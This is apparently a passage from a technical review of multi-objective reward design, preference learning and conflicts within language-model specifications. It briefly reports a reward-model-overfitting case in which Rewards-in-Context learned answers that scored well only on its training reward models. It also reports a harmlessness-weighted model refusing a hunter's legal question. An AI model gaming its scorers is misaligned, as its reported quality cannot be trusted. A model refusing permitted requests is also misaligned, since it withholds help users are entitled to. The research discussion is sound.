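*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that avoiding every conflict leaves training stuck in poor compromises. Its method reduces the penalty for harming one objective when the others gain enough from the same action. Suppose a token's advantage is +3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, each with a weight of 0.5. An ordinary weighted sum gives +0.5. With the method's temperature set to 1, about 9% of the harmlessness penalty remains, and the sum becomes +1.4. This may help training get past a temporary setback, but a developer who puts safety first would probably not want large gains in helpfulness to cancel safety penalties.

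### Priorities and limits in place of weights

Reducing the weight on an objective may have almost no effect. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on their length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, hoping to shift training toward correctness. On AIME, these reductions changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Writing briefly is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learned within about 100 training steps to keep its answers short, and correctness fell during that time.

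A more effective remedy was to give the length reward only to correct answers. A short correct answer then earns 2, a long correct answer earns 1 and any wrong answer earns 0. Unlike the formula in *EvoIdeator*, this puts the priorities in the intended order. Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
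|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length rewarded always | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded always | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO and the conditional reward, the model became more accurate than it was before training and still kept most of its answers short. The weight also began to work as expected, and lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

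Fang and colleagues' mathematics results support the same conclusion. ORPG compares lengths only among correct answers and gives the correctness gradient priority. Its average accuracy was 66.7%, against 65.5% for the untrained model and 60.7% for GRPO. Simply adding the separate gradients, while still comparing lengths only among correct answers, gave 66.0%. Most of ORPG's advantage over GRPO therefore probably comes from how it treats length, and little from how it reconciles gradients. The ranking also depends on the length limit. ORPG's answers averaged 2,554 tokens, and when Fang and colleagues cut every answer off at 2,048 tokens, GRPO led by 51.1% to 47.0%.

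A developer can also set a limit on harm. The best-known example is Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. Training uses the Lagrangian method to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. As with the delivery robot, a limit on the average can still allow serious harm in individual cases.

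Some later researchers have kept the separate scores but dropped the limit. Fang and colleagues use a reward model and a cost model like those in Safe RLHF, but treat both as objectives to maximise. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with one constraint for each trade-off a user might want. They consider the Lagrangian method too inefficient for so many constraints and such a large model, so they turn the constraints into a penalty.

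### Averaging the parameters of separate models

All of these methods produce one model with one trade-off. To offer users a choice, a developer could train a model for every set of weights, but each would need its own training run. Rewarded soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one run per objective. The developer trains one model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants:

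$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_m w_m\, \theta^{(m)}$$

Here $\theta^{(m)}$ is the list of parameters of the model trained on reward $m$. A new trade-off needs no further training.

The method relies on the averaged model behaving like a mixture of the originals, which isn't guaranteed. A coin toss between the delivery robot's policies A and C averages (5, 5), but a network whose parameters are halfway between theirs could do better or worse. In one of Tan and colleagues' results, the reward models gave two models trained on single rewards (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of (−0.35, 1.12) and (1.91, −1.23), so a coin toss between them would average (0.78, −0.06). Rewarded soups scored (−0.68, −0.09), which is less helpful than either. The same happened with a smaller model. When another language model judged the answers, the soup's helpfulness fell between that of the two single-reward models,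 so the size of the failure depends on how the answers are scored.

### One model that takes the weights in its prompt

He and colleagues put the weights at the start of the prompt and train one model to respond to them. The approach resembles the weight-conditioned networks for robots, but the training objective does more than maximise the weighted reward. It also penalises the model if its average rewards are too far from the weights. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the target average rewards are also 0.7 and 0.3.

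The second part lets the method reach compromises that a weighted sum misses. He and colleagues show this with a simple agent that can either fish or gather wood. Training on weighted sums tended to produce agents that did almost nothing but one or the other. Their method trained a single agent that brought back fish and wood in roughly the requested proportions.

The penalty makes sense only if the rewards have a suitable scale, since a reward model's score of 0.7 has no natural meaning. The penalty can also lower a reward that is above its target. He and colleagues accept this because they want the model to follow the user's preferences, and a higher score does not always mean that it does.

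To keep costs down, they balance the two parts of the objective using the scores of the answers, without computing a full gradient for each reward. This made it possible to train a model with 7 billion parameters on a single graphics card. They compared the sets of trade-offs by hypervolume:

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' method | 14.2 | 10.2 |
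| Rewards-in-Context | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Separate training for five sets of weights | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.1 | 8.9 |

Rewards-in-Context is an earlier method that puts target scores in the prompt and learns from example answers. The separately trained models were at a disadvantage because there were only five of them, while the other methods covered 11 sets of weights. With He and colleagues' method, raising a weight also moved the results in the right direction every time, but rewarded soups did nearly as well, with an average rank correlation of 0.98 compared with 1.00.

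### Training on the weights that score worst

A model conditioned on reward weights must be trained on many different weights, and the best way to choose them depends on the objectives. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, compared three ways of drawing weights at random. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness.

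Their method, MAESTRO, changes the selection during training. In each round, the model answers some prompts that begin with weights, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The program then makes the weights with the lowest weighted scores more likely, draws a new batch and trains the model on it. In effect, the model trains against an opponent that looks for the preferences it serves worst:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

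where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $p$ is the distribution from which the program draws the weights, and $J_{\mathbf{w}}$ is here the weighted reward alone. To prevent a reward with larger numbers from dominating the choice of weights, the program compares answers by a smoothed version of their rank within the batch.

A model may score lowest on weights where it has little left to learn. Suppose a delivery robot already follows the best policy for every set of weights, and scores 10 when only speed or only safety counts but 5 when they have equal weight. The opponent would keep choosing equal weights, although the robot can't improve there. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible score would avoid this, but finding that score requires training a separate model for each set of weights.

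Lee and colleagues report the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives they tested. They also compared training costs for harmlessness and helpfulness:

| Method | Models to store | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training for 11 sets of weights | 11 | 101.9 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.1 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.5 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 9.0 |

Each of the 11 separate runs took about 9.3 GPU-hours, roughly the same as MAESTRO's single run. The saving therefore comes from training one model instead of several, and other methods that need only one ordinary run should save about as much. The opponent instead improves coverage, and none of the three fixed ways of drawing weights matched it on humour and helpfulness.

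Lee and colleagues also swapped the objectives in the prompt without retraining. A model trained on one pair of objectives could still trade off the other pair. With the same prompts, its results covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's. This suggests the model had learned something general about following stated weights.

### A small set of models

Kim and colleagues choose a few models so that, for any weighted sum of the rewards, at least one model is close to optimal. Their algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), starts with a grid of weights, trains a new model only for weights where the existing ones might not be good enough, and then removes redundant models.

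Suppose that, in the delivery robot example, B scores (6, 6) and the owner will accept a loss of up to 20%. The algorithm first finds A and C, which each score 10 when all the weight is on the objective they favor. The best possible score is convex in the weight, so at equal weights it can be at most 10, the average of those two scores. A and C score only 5 there, so the algorithm trains a policy for equal weights and finds B, which scores 6. At a weight of 0.25 on speed, the best possible score is at most 8, halfway between 10 and 6. C already scores 7.5, which is within 20% of 8, so the algorithm doesn't need to train another policy. Finally, it can discard B and keep two of the three policies it trained, because the 5 that A and C score at equal weights is within 20% of B's 6.

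In their experiments, the grid grew quickly with the number of rewards, but the number of policies the algorithm had to produce did not:

| Task | Rewards | Grid of weights | Policies produced | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

For the safety and assistant tasks, Kim and colleagues made the policies by combining existing models as they generated text, so each new policy took little computation to produce. For the other two tasks, they had to train each policy. The HelpSteer data has 19 rewards, and they built the set of policies using four rewards that overlapped little. Results were only moderately worse when they tested the set on all 19.

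At the same final size, PALM's sets of policies usually had smaller worst-case losses than sets built from evenly spaced or random weights. The comparison favors PALM because it produced more policies and then selected among them, while the other methods kept every policy they trained. The proven upper limit on the number of models is very loose. For two rewards, the limit is more than 500 models for a guarantee of staying within 20% of the best score, plus a small fixed allowance.

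Evenly spaced weights can produce a redundant model. In one example from the safety task, Kim and colleagues asked the policies whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The policy with equal weights gave nearly the same answer as one of the extremes. PALM instead chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which produced an answer unlike either extreme. A developer who can review only three models would learn more from PALM's selection.

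### Whether higher scores mean better answers

Most of these results are scores from reward models, often the same ones used in training. They show that a method can raise these scores, but not that people get better answers. Fang and colleagues, for instance, used the same two models to train ORPG and to score its usefulness and harmlessness. Human evaluation would be stronger evidence, as He and colleagues acknowledge, but they say they follow standard practice in using reward models. Liu and colleagues' results for mathematics and programming are more reliable, because a program can check whether an answer is correct.

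Lee and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward model matters by rescoring the same answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the scores for Rewards-in-Context fell sharply, apparently because it had learned to produce answers that scored well only on the reward models used to train it.

Tan and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judge answers from six training methods. On harmlessness, the reward model ranked the GAPO method fifth, while the judge ranked it second. The method that the reward model ranked first came third with the judge. Tan and colleagues' own method had the best average of helpfulness and harmlessness under both scorers, but a developer's choice among the other methods would have depended on the scorer. The judge isn't necessarily right either, since it is also a language model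 and may have preferences that people don't share.

An example from MAESTRO shows that an answer can score highly without being good. Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, it listed several, including deer and turkey, and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. That setting rewards refusal, but a refusal gives a hunter no information about licences or the law.

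## Why trade-offs are hard to state in advance

People usually have to state a trade-off, whether as a weight, a limit or a written rule, before they know how the agent will behave. They can misjudge the effect of a number, leave out something that matters, fix a trade-off that ought to vary, or write rules that contradict each other. For example, a developer who puts all the weight on harmlessness may not expect the model to refuse a hunter's question about what is legal to hunt.

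### Tuning a reward until the behaviour looks acceptable

Hayes and colleagues have five objections to the usual routine of adjusting rewards and penalties until the agent behaves acceptably:

1. The search is partly blind. The engineer tries a few rewards and stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far worse than the best one available.
2. Engineers make trade-offs that belong to other people, and have to guess how each change to the reward will affect behaviour.
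3. A single total makes the agent's decisions hard to explain afterwards.
4. Some preferences don't fit into a sum of rewards, such as a wish for fair outcomes among several people.
5. People change their minds, and an agent trained on one total then needs retraining.

The wet clutch studies illustrate the first objection, because the 2012 team's reward worked acceptably although better policies existed. These studies involve only one machine, so they can't establish how often hand-made rewards have this problem.

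Predicting what a reward will do is hard even for specialists. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. It then studied the practice on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

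Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 choices of the four numbers and ranked the choices by true score. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and trained again, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (rank correlation 0.07). Changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. A designer who finds good numbers by trial and error may therefore have found numbers that suit only one set-up of one algorithm.

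In a second experiment, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to design a reward for the same task. 25 of the 30 final rewards made the right behaviour optimal when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when the food and water were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward shows what went wrong. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. In the smaller version of the grid, opposite corners are nine steps apart. Suppose the agent walks from the water to the food, eats for ten steps (the average time before thirst returns) and walks back thirsty. Ignoring discounting, it earns

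$$9 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 1 + 9 \times (-0.05) = 14.05$$

over 28 steps, or about 0.50 per step. It could earn 0.5 per step by standing at the water and drinking, without the 61% risk of getting thirsty before it reaches the food. So the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. With the food three steps away, the same trip earns 0.71 per step and the reward works.

Most participants (83%) chose at least some rewards by judging how good each state was in itself. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. The participant in the example did, and had remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water.

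This was one toy task and one hour of work. But it was easier than a real trade-off in one respect, because it had a single goal and everyone knew exactly how the researchers would score it.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Driving has many objectives and no agreed way to combine them into one score. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning, and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total than the parked car.

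The other two passed that test but still tolerated far too many crashes. To see how this happens, suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points if the car completes it, and 50 points minus a penalty $C$ if the car crashes halfway. Staying parked earns 0. If the car completes $n$ trips for every crash, driving and parking are equally good when

$$100n + 50 - C = 0$$

The car has then driven $10n + 5$ km per crash, which equals $C/10$. A penalty of 40 makes the crash better than parking. A penalty of 150 still allows a crash every 15 km, even though it exceeds the reward for a whole trip. The designer would need a penalty of 10 million to require a million kilometres between crashes.

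None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An agent crashes constantly early in training, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this but suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, so that the low penalty is a temporary training aid rather than part of the definition of good driving.

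In 13 of the 19 papers, the agent also received reward for habits that usually accompany good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. One team reported that its car missed the best line through bends partly because the reward kept it in the centre of the track. All eight teams that described their design process to the reviewers had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the agent drove satisfactorily.

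Trial and error catches some mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in these rewards, such as one that lets a car collect points for progress by circling forever, and they suspect that the designers had noticed and removed them. They also approve of changing a reward when the designer learns something about what the task requires from an agent's behaviour. Iteration works well when failures show up quickly in a simulator and do no harm, but it is much less useful for preventing a crash that happens once in 100,000 km.

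Designers can also miss situations in which a reward fails. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that designers have particular training scenarios in mind, and that the same reward may fail in a new one, such as unfamiliar terrain. Testing in harder scenarios doesn't always reveal these failures. In simulations from *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), one scene that exposed a faulty driving reward was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which a simple measure of difficulty would have rated as easy.

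A designer could also test a reward directly, without training an agent. Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a reward matches what people want, but *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has since proposed one. The measure compares a person's preferences between sets of trajectories with the preferences that the reward implies, so it is only as reliable as the person's stated preferences.

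### Objectives that nobody listed

A designer who sets every weight correctly can still forget an objective. If a driving reward covers progress but not comfort, the car may accelerate and brake harshly because the reward doesn't penalize this. Official measures have gaps too. Miles per collision, for example, covers only two of the eight kinds of outcome that Knox and colleagues list, and omits others such as fuel, wear and obeying the law.

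Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under some conditions an omission can cost more than everything the agent achieves. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. Once the limit binds, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
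- The robot maximises a proxy, a utility function that includes some of the attributes but not all.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, or rises forever.

If the robot settles in one state, every attribute omitted from its objective must be at the lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little further to improve one that the objective includes.

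That need not be a disaster, since the lowest level may be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions for a large loss. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any standard the person names. Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the person's utility ends up below any level they name.

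Suppose the delivery robot's owner cares about speed $x$ and quietness $y$, both measured relative to an ordinary delivery, and going faster makes more noise, so that $x + y \le 0$. The owner's utility has diminishing returns:

$$U = -2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$$

The robot's reward mentions only speed.

| Speed | Quietness | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| −1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
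| 1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.1 |
| 6 | −6 | −64.0 |

The owner gains at first because the robot started out too slow and quieter than anyone needed. After the third row, each extra unit of speed helps less and each lost unit of quietness hurts more. The loss would grow without limit if noise could, but a real robot has a maximum volume, so the practical question is how bad the outcome is at that volume.

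The result depends heavily on the shape of the utility function. If the owner valued both attributes at the same constant rate, with $U = x + y$, moving down the table would not change the owner's utility. With $U = 2x + y$, utility would rise at every step. But the theorem applies to every continuous proxy that rises with each listed attribute, so when its conditions hold, no choice of weights among the listed attributes can make up for the missing one.

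Designers often omit an attribute from the objective because it is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and community well-being is hardest. In their calculations, a proxy made from any two of these four attributes eventually led to a loss.

The first of two remedies they consider is for the robot to leave every unlisted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has said what the unlisted attributes are, and it can rule out useful changes. For example, a robot starting in the first row of the table could not speed up at all.

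The second remedy is for the owner to check regularly and change the proxy. In the example, the owner would reward speed at first and stop at the third row. If they noticed only at the fourth row, they would switch to rewarding quietness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such checks guarantee improvement if the robot never gives up some of one attribute without gaining some of another, and if it changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks. The owner must also know which attributes matter most at each point, so this remedy is more useful to someone who can't put everything in the proxy than to someone who has forgotten noise altogether.

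Keeping the objectives separate makes some errors easier to find, as in the example of the robot that smashed a vase. But a list of objectives is also a specification, and it can have the same gaps as a single reward. A Pareto front of speed and safety contains no information about noise, so the robot's owner could study every policy on it and still choose one that wakes the neighbors.

### Trade-offs that change with the situation

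The table also shows that the right exchange rate can change while the owner's preferences stay the same. In the first row, a small gain in speed is worth 16 times as much as the same gain in quietness, but in the third row they are worth the same. A fixed weight that suits the robot's initial performance therefore no longer reflects the owner's preferences once the robot has improved.

Trade-offs also depend on outside circumstances. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, notes that the task varies with the region, the weather and the type of road. Knox and colleagues add that a car may serve different passengers, companies and regulators in different places, and that standards of acceptable driving vary with local culture.

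Suppose the delivery robot's owner gives speed a weight of 0.7 on dry days and 0.3 on icy ones, with the remaining weight on safety, and that half the days are icy. The robot has three policies, with (speed, safety) scores of (10, 0) for A, (4, 4) for B and (0, 10) for C. A's weighted score is 7 on dry days and 3 on icy ones, while C's is 3 on dry days and 7 on icy ones, so both average 5. B scores 4 every day. A robot that follows A on dry days and C on icy ones averages 7.

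A designer who knows that ice matters can solve this problem by giving the robot a thermometer. More generally, according to Knox and colleagues, a designer can either write a separate reward for each context or make the context part of what the agent observes. The second option allows a single reward to cover many contexts, but the designer still has to know which circumstances matter and how each should change the trade-off.

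Some changes in priorities come from the user, and no sensor can detect them. Hayes and colleagues mention a commuter who normally balances cost against time but has an important meeting today. Vamplew and colleagues argue that biological motives shift too, with different systems dominating depending on the state of the animal and its surroundings. This supports their case for learning about each objective separately.

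Switching policies can cause problems even when another policy is ready. In Hayes and colleagues' example of buying military equipment, a government that changes course may pay penalties on cancelled orders, retrain personnel and have unbalanced forces for a time. Limiting these problems is then an objective too. A prepared set of policies also doesn't help with a concern that no one had thought of when the agent was trained, because the agent has learned nothing about it.

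### Conflicts between written rules

Developers of language models also describe the behaviour they want in written documents, often called model specifications. These documents avoid numerical weights and can cover far more concerns than a reward function, but their instructions can still conflict.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After adding versions slanted towards each value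 and dropping failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each value $v$, the researchers scored every answer from 0, if it strongly opposed the value, to 6, if it strongly favoured it. They measured disagreement on a request $x$ among a group of models $M$ by

$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

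where $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$'s answer and STD is the standard deviation. They counted disagreement as high from 1.5 upwards. Five models with scores of 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1, for example, have a standard deviation of about 1.7. Out of roughly 300,000 distinct requests, more than 70,000 divided most of the models.

Models from different companies might disagree simply because their developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Three language models acted as judges, and a majority vote decided whether to flag an answer as breaking the specification or as unclear. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind:

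| Requests | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative. When five models give very different answers, we might expect at least one to comply with the specification. Zhang and colleagues argue that if none does, the specification is probably at fault. The examples they examined by hand support this explanation, although the requests may also have been harder. For instance, the specification told models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricted dangerous information. On some requests that might have been legitimate research, models risked breaking one of these rules whether they answered or refused.

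A specification can also be too vague to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous neighbourhood asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges rated all the answers as compliant.

The judges often read the rules differently. Pairs of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a user asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. One judge found no false statement in the answer, while another considered the omission a failure of factual accuracy.

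These figures don't show how often users run into contradictions, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. The judges were language models, and no human panel checked all their verdicts. The study is stronger evidence that contradictions exist and that disagreement between models is an easy way to find them.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec explains that broad goals such as helping the user and preventing harm can't settle cases where they conflict (OpenAI, 2025). It therefore sets out a chain of command, in which every policy and instruction has a level of authority and the model should follow the higher one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a safety rule that no user or developer can override takes priority. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, their request outranks the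 policy against abuse, because that policy is only a default.

This is a priority order, as in lexicographic methods, but it ranks instructions instead of outcomes. Nobody has to decide how many units of helpfulness a unit of safety is worth, but the difficulty is now in deciding whether a rule applies. The order is clear once a model has concluded that a request falls under a hard rule, but in many of Zhang and colleagues' cases it was unclear whether the request did. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, makes the related criticism that in most of the worked examples the right answer is obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show where the boundary is.

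Developers can revise written rules the way engineers revise rewards. Zhang and colleagues suggest using cases where the judges disagree to find clauses that need a clearer definition or another example. OpenAI has published 596 test prompts that cover 225 specific points in its specification, and plans to add harder and more realistic ones. It also continues to revise the specification. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits.

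## Learning the trade-off from people

Someone who can't say how much weight speed should get may still know which of two deliveries they preferred. Wirth (2017) argues in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that people usually find such judgements easier than putting numbers on what they want. An algorithm can then infer the trade-off from their choices.

### From choices to weights

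Most methods use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the more two options differ in utility, the more reliably a person picks the better one. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version with adjustable noise, in which the probability of preferring option $x$ to option $y$ is

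$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x)-u(y))/c}}$$

Here $u$ is the person's utility function and $c$ sets the noise. If $c$ is close to 0, the person almost always picks the better option, and if $c$ is very large, they choose almost at random.

With a weight of $w$ on speed, the delivery robot's fastest policy, A (10, 0), scores $20w - 10$ more than its safest, C (0, 10). If $c = 1$, an owner with $w = 0.5$ prefers A half the time. That share rises to 73% at $w = 0.55$, 88% at $w = 0.6$ and 99.8% at $w = 0.8$.

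An owner who never makes mistakes and prefers A to C must therefore have a weight above 0.5. If the owner's answers are noisy, choosing A over C is only evidence that the weight is above 0.5. If every weight from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, one such choice raises the probability of this from 50% to 93%.

Now suppose the owner prefers the compromise, B (4, 4), to both A and C. B scores 4 at any weight, so preferring it to A implies a weight below 0.4, and preferring it to C implies a weight above 0.6. No weight satisfies both. If a program fits one anyway, the best fit is 0.5, where the model gives each of these answers a probability of only 27%. The robot would then follow A or C, which the owner has just rejected. If the program also fits $c$, it makes the noise as large as possible and models the owner as choosing at random. But the owner may be consistent and judge each delivery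 by its lower score. More questions won't help until the program allows a different form of utility function.

A Gaussian process is one way to allow this. It fits a curve or surface to the answers without choosing its shape in advance, and estimates how uncertain the fit is at each point. An engineer can build in the assumption that more of every objective is better by adding comparisons with a known answer, such as B over the dominated policy D. The program usually needs more answers for this than it would to fit a single weight.

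Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, modelled users' utility with Gaussian processes and compared ways of asking about preferences. Ranking or grouping several options led to better estimates of utility and better final choices with fewer questions than comparing pairs, partly because each question yields more information. A ranking of four options, for example, contains six pairwise comparisons. In their user study, people liked ranking best and grouping least, although they found ranking slightly more effort than comparing pairs and felt less well understood with it. The team also used its tool with the city of Amsterdam in a project on traffic regulation.

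### Choosing what to ask

Some questions don't help the robot decide what to do. Once it knows that the weight on speed is above 0.5, it should follow A, so it doesn't need to ask whether the weight is 0.6 or 0.9.

Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, build a method on this idea for robots that carry materials around a factory. A user draws traffic rules on a map, such as areas to avoid, and each rule has an unknown weight, measured in seconds. The cost of a route is its travel time $t$ plus the weights $\mathbf{w}$ multiplied by $\boldsymbol\phi$, which counts how many segments of the route break each rule. If the user prefers route $i$ to route $j$, the weights must satisfy

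$$(\boldsymbol\phi^i - \boldsymbol\phi^j)\cdot \mathbf{w} \le t^j - t^i$$

Suppose a detour takes 90 seconds, and a shortcut takes 60 seconds but has three segments inside an area to avoid. A user who picks the shortcut would accept at most 10 extra seconds to avoid each segment. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The program then offers a new route that is best for some of the remaining weights. It stops when all the remaining weights lead to the same routes, which eventually happens because there are finitely many routes.

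This version assumes that users never make mistakes, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights. *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (Wilde, 2020) also develops a version that allows for errors and chooses questions by how much the robot could lose by acting on the wrong weights. The delivery robot loses only 0.2 points per delivery if it confuses 0.49 with 0.51, but 6 points if it confuses 0.2 with 0.8. In simulations, this approach substantially outperformed earlier ways of choosing questions.

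Novoseller and colleagues choose the questions by random sampling. Their program draws two guesses from its current beliefs about the task and the person's utility, works out the best policy for each guess, runs both policies and asks the person which result was better. The guesses and their policies differ widely at first, but later both policies tend to be good, which matters when each trial uses a lot of resources.

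### People who revised their own rules

Wilde and colleagues tested their method on 31 people, most of them from a university engineering faculty. Each participant drew between 10 and 38 rules for a simulated factory, with a median of 21. The program first planned routes that followed every rule as closely as possible. It then asked each participant up to 20 times to choose between the current route and an alternative, showing how long each route would take and which rules it would break.

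All but one participant accepted at least one alternative. Participants chose the alternative in 44% of the comparisons and rejected the original route at some point for 62% of the tasks they saw. Before the comparisons, routes took on average 1.81 times as long as they would have without any rules. Afterwards they took 1.55 times as long, and the differences between participants had roughly halved. People who had drawn more rules were more likely to accept alternatives.

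These results are good evidence that people write rules without knowing how much the rules will compromise other objectives, but weaker evidence that the revised rules were better. The program started with the strictest weights and could only relax them, so participants could not make a rule stricter. The robot also became less predictable, which the rules were partly meant to prevent. Participants' ratings of how well they had specified its behaviour stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout the study.

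### Learning objectives that have no score

These methods assume that the program can already measure each objective and only needs the weights. If nobody has a formula for an objective, such as "moves calmly", the program must learn the objective itself from comparisons.

*LEMUR* does this for several people ("teachers") at once. The agent first explores widely without any reward. It then shows each teacher pairs of short clips and trains a separate reward model on that teacher's answers. Each model is fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, where a clip's utility is the sum of its rewards. The agent recalculates the rewards for all its stored experience and trains six policies, each with different weights on the teachers. It repeats the questions and the training as it improves.

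The main tests used scripted teachers with opposing aims, such as running fast and saving energy, on four simulated tasks. Averaging the learned rewards, or training one reward model on all the teachers' answers, produced agents that made almost no progress. This comparison favours LEMUR because each teacher's score came from the policy that suited that teacher best, and LEMUR had six policies while these two methods had one each. PbMORL is a fairer comparison because it also had six policies, though it pooled the teachers' answers. LEMUR's hypervolume was about 60% higher than PbMORL's on one task and similar on the other three, given the variation between runs.

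LEMUR normally used 3,900 answers from each scripted teacher, although 260 were enough to learn adequate policies on one task. In the only test with human teachers, the researchers themselves each answered 200 questions in under half an hour. The gaits differed visibly between the teacher who wanted speed and the one who wanted calm movement, but this test can't show how well the method would perform with people who don't know how it works.

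An agent can also seek out experiences that will make good questions. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train several copies of the networks that predict rewards and the results of actions. Where the copies disagree, the agent is uncertain, and it adds a bonus for this when it scores a plan:

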